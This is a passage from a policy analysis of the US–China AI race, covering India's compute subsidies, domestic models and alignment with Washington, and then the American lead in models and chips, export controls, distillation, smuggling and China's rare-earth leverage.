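Governments have discussed closer ties too. Carney toured Europe in September, and McElroy's *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (2026) links the trip to the search for a way around American dominance. Before a Canada–EU summit in Montreal that autumn, a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts called for a Middle Power Charter. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) calls for extending the charter to global AI rules. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help bring middle powers together.

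### Pressing the leaders to slow down

Middle powers could also use their combined influence to restrain the race. If the race continues, their security depends on a superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI, and then respecting weaker countries' independence. They share the danger but have no chance of winning, so in models like Roussel and colleagues' they have more reason than either superpower to want a pause.

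Middle powers could threaten to stop supplying whichever country refused to slow down, but an embargo would mostly hurt the United States, because China already cannot buy the best chips or chipmaking machines. Washington would probably see an embargo as siding with China, which is a risk for Japan and South Korea because they rely on American troops for their defence.

Helping to verify an agreement looks more promising. Inspectors would need sales records for chips and chipmaking machines, and Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies hold many of them. In 1986, the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered similar help with monitoring a halt to nuclear tests, but the United States kept testing until 1992. Middle powers can make an agreement easier to check, but only if the superpowers want one.

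A coalition would be easy to divide. The United States could offer one member early access to a new model or better terms for chips, as it has for the UAE, and threaten another with tariffs or tighter cloud contracts. Each government might reasonably take the private deal if it doubted that the others would hold out. Brookings proposes giving access to shared computing power only to members that keep contributing, but this would help only once there was enough computing power that members would not want to lose it. The EU has trouble getting even its own members to agree. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, but France had at first opposed the idea.

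## India between the two powers

India is following several of these strategies at once. It has joined American supply-chain agreements, it subsidises Indian models, and its best-known AI company sells access to Chinese models. India has more to offer than most middle powers, including 1.4 billion people and a huge software industry, but it has no frontier model and makes no advanced AI chips.

### Strategic autonomy

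Indian governments have avoided permanent alliances since independence in 1947. During the Cold War, Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of countries that joined neither bloc. Officials now prefer the term "strategic autonomy", which means working with any power when it suits India while staying free to refuse. India belongs to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia, and to BRICS with China and Russia.

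Indians also remember being refused technology. In the 1980s the United States would not sell India one of the most powerful Cray supercomputers, because it could help design weapons. An Indian state laboratory built a substitute, PARAM, by 1991. PARAM ran on imported British chips, though people still cite it as proof that India can manage alone.

More recent scares have involved AI chips and office software. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would have limited most countries, including India, to about 50,000 advanced chips over two years. The Trump administration dropped it in May. In July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, and Microsoft then locked the company out of its email. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court.

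The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, defines sovereignty as "the ability to keep working when something outside your control changes". On this view, India doesn't have to own every layer of the technology, but no decision in Washington, Beijing or Silicon Valley should be able to shut down an Indian hospital.

### Paying for compute

The government's main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore over five years (a crore is 10 million). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts that at about $1.3 billion. The five biggest American spenders exceed that amount every day.

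About 44% of the money is for compute. The state selects companies to install AI chips and subsidises their use, so a startup or university pays about Rs 65 (roughly 70 US cents) for an hour on one chip. The original target was 10,000 chips, and India had around 38,000 by late 2025.

Few people seem to be using the 38,000 chips. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a total of 9.3 million chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The chips could supply that in ten days if they all ran without a break, and it is only a little over three times what DeepSeek used to train V3. The total may leave out large blocks of chips set aside for Indian model developers, so actual use is probably higher. But a senior official also complained of "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders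 likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

The government's answer is to let the companies sell spare capacity to anyone in the world at commercial rates. In its next round, for another 10,000 chips, it also plans to buy five years of computing time in advance. At the average winning bid in earlier rounds, about Rs 115 an hour, buying every hour would cost around Rs 5,000 crore, more than the mission's original compute budget of Rs 4,568 crore. Users would pay some of it back, but taxpayers would bear the loss if users still didn't come.

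Yet Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) describes well-funded Indian AI companies that were struggling to get chips, memory and power that same month. Both reports can be true. More than two-thirds of the chips in the mission's first round were Nvidia H100s, a model announced in 2022, and spare hours on those are of little use to a robot maker that needs a chip inside its machine or a developer that wants a large cluster of the newest type.

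Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that India should spend the money on data instead of chips. Chips get cheaper whatever India does and are nearly worthless after about eight years, whereas nobody else is likely to collect good recordings and texts in hundreds of Indian languages. This is a strong argument if India can always buy chips when it needs them. If it can't, even ageing chips already in the country are worth much more than their resale price.

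### Indian models and Chinese ones

The mission is backing 20 Indian model projects. Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). BharatGen, a group of universities led by IIT Bombay, makes models for many Indian languages, and Gnani.ai has a model that listens and replies in speech. *All About India's Indigenous AI LLM Models* (Madgula, 2026) describes how all three unveiled models around the time of the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi.

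These developers have the best chance in Indian languages. India's constitution lists 22, and hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones, on which speaking is much easier than typing. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam, says almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, explains that the company trains its models from scratch in India and treats adapting them to local customers as part of the product.

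India's models are well behind in general ability. Raghavan says Sarvam will soon launch a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity and biology, which he thinks small models can't handle. The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model of that size in July 2025. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but the economist Shruti Rajagopalan also judges India's models "promising but narrow" in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*.

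The gap became embarrassing in November 2026. In a speech reported in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), Raghavan compared the use of foreign AI to colonial trade, saying India had once exported cotton and imported cloth and was now exporting data and importing intelligence. That same week, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies. It offers Sarvam's own model and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI.

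Critics asked why Sarvam, which had received subsidised chips to build Indian AI, was selling Chinese AI. The founders replied that private investors had paid for the chips behind Token Factory and that the revenue would help fund Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported that the government defended the company, saying its support was for developing Indian models and that Sarvam's commercial services were separate. The state has an interest in Sarvam's success, since it was due to receive a 1–2% stake in return for the subsidised compute (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*).

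The founders' defence is mostly convincing. Users' data stays in India, and DeepSeek cannot take back a model that Sarvam has downloaded. But Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on a single DeepSeek model, which suggests that many customers find the Chinese model better or cheaper for their work. Those customers will also depend on DeepSeek to publish its next model. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame Sarvam less than the government, which picked a few champions without building an industry around them.

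The Indian government is much warier of Chinese companies holding Indians' data than of Chinese software that runs under Indian control. In April 2020 it began requiring investors from neighbouring countries to seek approval. After a border clash with China killed 20 Indian soldiers that June, it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Yet in January 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

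### Chips, people and payments

India's chip programme has progressed faster than its AI programme. The government has approved 12 projects with committed investment of Rs 1.64 lakh crore, roughly $18 billion, and three had begun commercial production by August 2026. Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a think tank, lists the main ones in *Build, Not Buy* (2026): Micron's assembly and testing plant in Gujarat, a Tata packaging plant in Assam, and a factory that Tata is building at Dholera with PSMC of Taiwan. In 2026 Tata signed a memorandum with ASML, whose machines it wants to use at Dholera.

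None of these plants will make frontier AI processors. The Dholera factory is designed to make older types of chip, with features of 28 nanometres or more, used in cars, appliances and power supplies. India will keep importing its AI chips for many years.

Skilled people are India's greatest strength, but many of them leave. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, and Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, took their first degrees in India. The think tank MacroPolo traced leading researchers who had published at a major AI conference. Of those with a first degree from India, nearly all had gone abroad in 2019 and about four-fifths had in 2022. India also spends only 0.6% of its GDP on research and development, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, compared with about 3.5% in the United States.

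The Indian state's digital systems are a more unusual asset. Aadhaar gives more than 1.3 billion people an identity number linked to their fingerprints and iris scans. UPI lets anyone with a phone and a bank account send money instantly, and it handled more than 20 billion payments in August 2025. An AI adviser for farmers could use these systems to confirm a farmer's identity and pay out a crop subsidy, so its developers would not need to build either service.

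Aadhaar and UPI are impressive, and Indians often cite them as proof that the country can outdo richer rivals cheaply. They are weak evidence that it could do so in frontier AI, because neither needed tens of thousands of the world's scarcest chips. They are much better evidence that India could spread AI quickly once it has good models, and Ding's theory holds that this spread matters most.

### The New Delhi summit

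In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first summit in a global series on AI to be held in a developing country. Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei attended. According to IANS's *India emerges as key player in global AI ecosystem* (2026), 91 "countries and international organisations" supported the New Delhi Declaration that followed, so the number of countries was slightly below 91.

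Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration, although the United States had refused to sign the one at the previous summit, in Paris. This one was easier to accept because it is voluntary. Governments agreed on broad aims such as wider access to AI, trustworthy systems and training for workers, but no one is required to share chips or delay models.

One practical result was the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform where countries can find AI projects that worked elsewhere and copy them. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could look up how an Indian state uses AI to screen for tuberculosis. Singh and colleagues ask in *For People, Planet, and Progress* whether the platform will become useful or be another well-meant scheme that few people use. Switzerland will host the next summit, so India will have less control over what happens to it.

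The summit was a diplomatic success for India because both rivals joined an agreement that India had drafted around the concerns of poorer countries. But it did not reduce India's dependence on either of them.

### Moving towards Washington

On February 20, during the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Deccan Chronicle's *India To Formally Join US-Led Pax Silica Today* lists nine countries that had signed earlier, including Japan, South Korea, Israel and the UAE. In *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), Bhandari writes that he had expected India to join eventually, but not so soon.

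Members agree that reliable supply chains matter to their shared economic security, and promise to explore joint projects in manufacturing, logistics, mineral processing and energy (The Quint). These commitments fall well short of guaranteeing a supply of chips. India and the United States also signed a bilateral addendum, the India–U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership, according to PIOTV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*. It adds to TRUST, a technology cooperation programme that the Biden administration started as iCET.

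India had good reasons to want calmer relations. In August 2025 Trump had raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. An interim trade deal eased the dispute in February 2026. Business Today (2026) reported that people in the industry saw the deal as reassurance about access to AI chips, although it did not change any export rules.

In November India went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which Pax Silica partners agree to draw up a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection. Jacob Helberg, the American official who launched Pax Silica, said the partners would treat their security as "a shared responsibility", as Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* reported. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by then, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins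 US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

The list could become the most demanding part of these agreements. If the partners decided to keep Chinese engineers or investors away from a certain type of chip packaging, India would have to choose between its partners and a supplier that its new factories may need. The partners have not yet published the list, so India has given up very little freedom so far.

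### The data-centre boom

India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on the income they earn from customers worldwide through data centres in India. NDTV's *21-Year Tax Holiday, Rs 2,000 Crore Safe Harbour* gives the length as 21 years, and other reports round it to 20.

A second rule covers a foreign company that runs its data centre through an Indian subsidiary. The tax office will accept that the subsidiary earns a profit of 15% on its costs. If running the centre costs $100 million, the subsidiary pays Indian tax on $15 million, however much its parent earns from the computers inside. Bloomberg Government's *India Data Center Safe Harbor Shows US States Must Stop Handouts* (2026) argues that this rule may matter more than the tax holiday, because it spares companies years of audits and lawsuits.

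Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon, October 2026), the most thorough study of the resulting boom, counts more than $300 billion of investment commitments in a year and expects India's data-centre capacity to at least triple within three years. Some of these commitments will come to nothing, and India is starting from a low base. EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026) puts installed capacity at about 1,575 megawatts, less than a third of the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus alone.

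Land and construction are cheap in India, and Tiwari and Goujon rank Mumbai as the world's second-cheapest big data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. But a typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals, and electricity is a bigger problem than its low generating cost suggests. In the second quarter of 2026, India wasted 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power, 11% of the total, because the grid could not carry it. That averages about 3.7 gigawatts, more than twice what all of India's data centres could draw, but the surplus comes during the day and often not where it is needed, and data centres also need power at night.

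Rhodium Group finds that India is building compute faster than Indians can use it. Existing capacity is "severely underutilized" at home even at subsidised prices, which matches what the official said about the IndiaAI Mission. The new data centres will therefore mainly serve foreign customers. The United States, by contrast, has more demand for computing than it can meet at home. It also wants to sell American AI around the world before China can offer a complete alternative.

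India's IT companies are useful to Washington for the same reason. They already install and maintain software for businesses everywhere, including in developing countries where American companies have little presence, and could do the same with American AI. Tiwari and Goujon conclude that India is central to American export strategy and cannot be neutral while it hosts foreign compute and deploys foreign models. They expect New Delhi to ask for three things in return:

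- reliable access to frontier models
- tariffs stable enough for companies to move factories to India
- a real role in making things for America's allies

Several factors could pull India towards China. Indian factories depend on Chinese parts and materials, and Beijing has been obstructing India's efforts to replace China as a manufacturing hub. Chinese models are attractive to Indian developers, whose attempts to build frontier models from scratch have gone badly. Chinese AI companies are short of chips and would like to rent India's spare ones. Washington made this harder in November by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

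There is good evidence that India matters to American exporters, but it is less clear that this has ended India's non-alignment. India is still in BRICS, and Sarvam runs Chinese models in India without any apparent objection from New Delhi. The AI boom does make a break with the United States more damaging to India. It would also do more damage to American interests, since Google alone has promised $15 billion for a site in Visakhapatnam that a break could leave idle.

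The data centre boom could meet resistance at home first. State governments offered cheap land and power in the hope of creating jobs, but a finished data centre employs very few people. Tiwari and Goujon think the states are the most likely to tighten their terms, as voters notice the missing jobs and worry about water, and that the national tax holiday is fairly safe.

### Military AI and the neighbours

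India has rivalries with two nuclear-armed neighbours, but its published military AI programme is small. The defence ministry set up a Defence AI Council and a project agency in 2019, with Rs 100 crore (roughly $12 million) a year for AI projects. In 2022 it presented 75 products, many for surveillance, logistics and translation. Indian officers have said the army used AI to combine intelligence during the four-day conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, but they have released too little detail for outsiders to judge how much it helped.

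That conflict also linked the two rivalries. In July 2025 Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, a deputy chief of the Indian army, said China had given Pakistan live information about Indian positions during the fighting. Pakistan denied receiving such help. Singh did not say that AI had produced the information, but AI is well suited to combining satellite images and radio signals quickly. India may therefore face Chinese military AI in a war with Pakistan, even if China does not join the fighting.

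India faces its own version of the security dilemma. Whatever it builds to keep up with China will look threatening to Pakistan, whose economy is about a tenth the size of India's. Pakistan would then have more reason to rely on Chinese help. Indian writers on AI sovereignty seldom discuss this. Srinivasan, for example, mentions defence only as one use alongside healthcare, farming and the courts.

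### Three answers to the risk of being cut off

Many Indian business leaders would rather use AI than invent it. Nandan Nilekani, who co-founded the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, argued in 2024 that India should leave the largest models to rich American companies and build useful things with them. This is by far the cheapest option, and it suits the IT industry.

It is also the most exposed. When Anthropic suspended Mythos in June 2026, foreign customers lost it almost at once, and an Indian bank whose fraud checks ran on such a model would have been in serious trouble. Open-weight models greatly reduce the danger. The bank could switch to a copy of a DeepSeek or Sarvam model running on chips already in India, and most of its services would get worse instead of stopping. But it would have to set this up in advance, and few companies like paying for a backup they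 may never use.

Bhandari thinks India should build the foundations itself. He complains that most of the government's recent AI papers treat compute as something to procure and never as something to make, and he considers the chip programme a better example because it "simply delivered". The comparison is a little unfair, since the chip programme began with Rs 76,000 crore, about seven times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission. He also wants India to ask what the world will need from it, not only what applications it can build on other people's infrastructure.

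A country that made its own AI chips would be much safer in a long embargo. India is very far from doing so, and getting there would require help from the countries that might cut it off, because its factories need Dutch machines, Taiwanese methods and American software. Bhandari's question about what the world needs is more promising. By common estimates, about a fifth of the world's chip designers work in India. Most work for foreign companies, which would suffer badly if Washington and New Delhi fell out. That already gives India some protection, and it would have more if Indian companies owned the designs.

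Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, considers full autonomy in AI an illusion because the technology depends on so many countries. IANS's *India must build ‘strategic agency’ in AI, not just autonomy* (2026) summarises a piece in which she instead proposes "strategic agency", the ability to "make choices that others must take seriously". India would build this through managed interdependence, with strong skills at home and many partners abroad. She suggests France, Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries for research and manufacturing, Singapore for regulation and technology, and the Gulf states for money and energy.

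Having many partners protects India well against a dispute with any one of them, except the United States. Joshi points out that the supercomputer the UAE is paying for in India will use chips from Cerebras, an American company. The Europeans and Singapore also buy most of their AI chips from American companies. If Washington stopped chip exports to India, none of these partners could replace the supply. Rao's approach works better for things India can get from several places, such as open-weight models, investment and electricity.

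Her idea of agency does offer some protection against Washington, if India can make itself costly to cut off. The data centres, the chip designers and the IT companies that sell American AI all help with this. The protection is weakest in a crisis over something Washington cares about more than its companies' profits, such as a war over Taiwan in which India stayed neutral.

India could prepare for that case whichever approach it prefers. Srinivasan wants the country to have at least two credible models of its own by 2030, along with tested fallback systems for critical services. Testing is the least expensive part of this, since a hospital could simply disconnect its foreign AI for one day a year and record everything that stopped working.

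## How large the American lead is and whether it can be held

The case for winning the race depends on the United States being able to stay well ahead of China. American companies have had the best models since 2023, but their lead has usually been less than a year. Their lead in chips is much bigger, and Washington tries to preserve it with export controls. Supporters think the controls keep China behind, while critics think they push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

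### Months between models

Researchers usually measure the American lead by how long Chinese developers take to match an American model. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score. By that score, Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

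These figures depend on how the gap is measured, because companies release models months apart. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 106 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if measured from the January model, which it has passed, but two months behind if measured from the July model, which it has yet to match. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores. In this example, a straight line between the two American models puts the gap at about 4.4 months.

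A gap measured in months also shrinks when progress speeds up, even if the difference in ability stays the same. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points, or about four months, behind the best closed ones. That implies progress of about two points a month. At four points a month, the same 8 points would equal two months.

Percentages can be even more misleading. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). But a model that scores 97.5% on a test makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 95%, which matters a lot to anyone who wants a model to work unsupervised.

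Hacking is one of the few AI abilities that governments have tested in detail. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it claimed that the model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model with its American counterpart, CAISI, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it below the leading American models at hacking.

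Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated computer networks. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. In July, the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It thinks the gap has broadly held since July. It also notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. Such comparisons leave out anything American companies have built but not released, so the real lead may be larger.

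### Chips and computing power

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye, who work with Epoch AI, started from satellite photographs. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units showed roughly how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate that the site probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the speed of Nvidia's H100, so the whole site is equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only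 about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

The Horinger site may be unrepresentative, but Cottier and Bye looked across China's main hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Huawei's total sales also suggest a large American lead. By the end of March 2026 the company had sold about 907,000 910Cs, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2's computing power.

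In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the speed of each and conclude that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Washington has restricted since December 2024. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only about a ninth as much computing power.

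Comparisons in H100s are based on a chip's top speed, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns is not a full measure of its usefulness. Fast links between chips can make up for slow chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, calculated that it delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip equivalent. It also uses about four times as much electricity. Software is also a disadvantage for Huawei. Epoch AI describes the programs for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and its researchers expected Chinese developers to keep training models on Western chips whenever they could get them.

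Many Chinese developers do get them, which helps to explain why a 25-fold gap in chip production has not put their models years behind. By the estimate that gives the United States 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%, the Americans have only five times as much. These ratios can be turned into a rough delay. If both countries grow at the tenfold yearly rate that Aschenbrenner assumed and know the same methods, then

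delay in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's compute ÷ laggard's compute)

A fivefold gap gives a delay of 8.4 months, close to the seven months Epoch AI measured. A 25-fold gap gives almost 17 months. The match is partly luck, because neither the growth rate nor the share of computing power each country uses for training is known precisely. But the formula explains how a huge lead in chips can accompany a modest lead in models. It also suggests that Chinese developers would fall much further behind if they had only Huawei's chips.

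*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud companies do not publish how much American computing power Chinese developers rent, and apparently do not share the figure with the US government either. If the amount is large, China has had more computing power than the counts suggest, and has more to lose if Washington cuts off access.

### Electricity, people and money

China's clearest advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme of new power stations that includes floating wind turbines off the southern coast. Cheap, plentiful power lets Chinese companies use less efficient chips. For now this helps only a little, because extra power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. It would help much more in the 2030s if China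 had solved its chip problems and American data centres were still waiting for grid connections.

The two countries are closer in talent than in chips. In MacroPolo's 2022 count, 47% of leading AI researchers had earned their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Many of America's best researchers are therefore Chinese graduates who might return home, and future graduates might never leave. According to the AI Index, China produced 41% of top papers, while the United States produced 50 notable models to China's 30. Both figures are imperfect because companies now keep much of their best research private.

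American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in the index's latest count. That figure excludes Chinese state funds and the money that large companies in both countries spend from their profits, and it does not measure how efficiently the money is used. Still, Chinese executives do feel the shortage of computing power. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that they played down expectations in January, and Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%.

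### How export controls work, and how they changed

American exporters need a licence to send chips above a certain speed to some countries and customers. Officials presume they will deny some applications and judge others on their merits. The rules also cover many chips made abroad. For example, a factory in Taiwan needs an American licence if it uses American software or machines to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer.

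The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 at AI calculations but had slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on it. In October 2023 Washington closed this gap by restricting chips based on their total speed, regardless of their links. It also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

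Chips could still reach China through other countries. The "diffusion rule" of January 2025 would have extended licensing to the whole world and capped India's chip purchases. Companies and allies protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement seems to have caused a misunderstanding. Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese AI companies with subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia had since bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. On May 31, 2026, a year after the announcement, the Commerce Department clarified that such purchases required licences. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explained that the requirement dated from 2023 and had never lapsed.

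Meanwhile Washington had loosened the rules on direct sales to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, from January 2026 it considered licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. There had to be enough chips for American buyers, an outside laboratory in the United States had to test them, and the customer had to guard against misuse. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029.

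The other way for Chinese companies to get around the controls was to rent chips abroad. A company that could not import an H100 could use one in a data centre in Johor over the internet. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.

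The threshold for "significant" is lower than the word suggests. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. DeepSeek used 2,048 equally fast chips to train V3. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between linked data centres, and those that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

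The administration rejected worldwide licensing, but its rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries it considers likely routes to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule exempts American-owned buyers from this requirement and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen that happen. Treasury also leads the trade and AI talks with China, so Beijing has some reason to hope the rule is negotiable.

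### How a lead leaks

Even perfect controls on chips would not stop China from learning what American developers know. The cheapest way to learn it is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The most valuable outputs show how the stronger model worked through a hard problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

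In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. The committee was arguing for tougher measures, and distillation cannot explain the efficient training methods that Chinese developers have devised and published. But a delay at one Chinese company suggests that distillation does matter. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but did not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation. American companies can look for suspicious accounts and hide their models' reasoning, but they cannot stop customers from keeping the answers they paid for.

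Espionage could close the gap faster, because a thief who copied a finished model would gain all its abilities at once. No theft of a frontier model has come to light. In the best-documented case of AI espionage, an American jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was involved with Chinese companies. Files like these help a rival avoid some expensive mistakes, but it still has to build the chips and data centres itself.

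Much knowledge spreads legally. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. American laboratories publish much less than they used to, while Chinese laboratories still publish a lot, so the Americans may now be learning more from open publication than they reveal through it.

Smugglers usually order servers through a company in a third country, which tells the seller it will use them itself and then ships them to China. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China this way in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of them were as fast as an H100, the chips smuggled that year had more computing power than all of Horinger has today.

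### China's hold on rare earths

China's ability to retaliate limits how far Washington can tighten export controls. China refines about 90% of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals with uses including magnets, lasers and chipmaking equipment. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to halt production.

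That same month Washington had blocked sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China under the 2023 rules. In July it let them resume. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was necessary to get China's shipments of critical materials moving again. This is the best evidence that China can use its rare earth exports as leverage to obtain chips.

In October 2025 Beijing went further and said it would require licences for goods made abroad with even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as Washington claims authority over foreign chips made with American technology. The two governments suspended some of their newest restrictions after Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month.

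Like chip controls, rare-earth restrictions have the drawback of encouraging the other side to find substitutes. In July 2025, the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so China's leverage should last for some time. It is strongest as a threat, since a long embargo would give every industrial country a reason to pay for alternatives.

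### Buying time or speeding up a rival

Chinese companies' forecasts support the view that controls give the United States more time. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The newspaper also reported that the November rule could delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Anonymous forecasts deserve some caution, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule does not guarantee. But companies that want investors and customers have little reason to exaggerate their own delays.

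Huawei cannot easily fill the gap. Shilov (2026) reported that the company could not make enough chips for its customers at home, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. In 2025 one of its executives had claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

It is less clear how much the controls add to the American lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind American ones. That is only two months more than the average lag since 2023, and well short of the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought could make a war lopsided.

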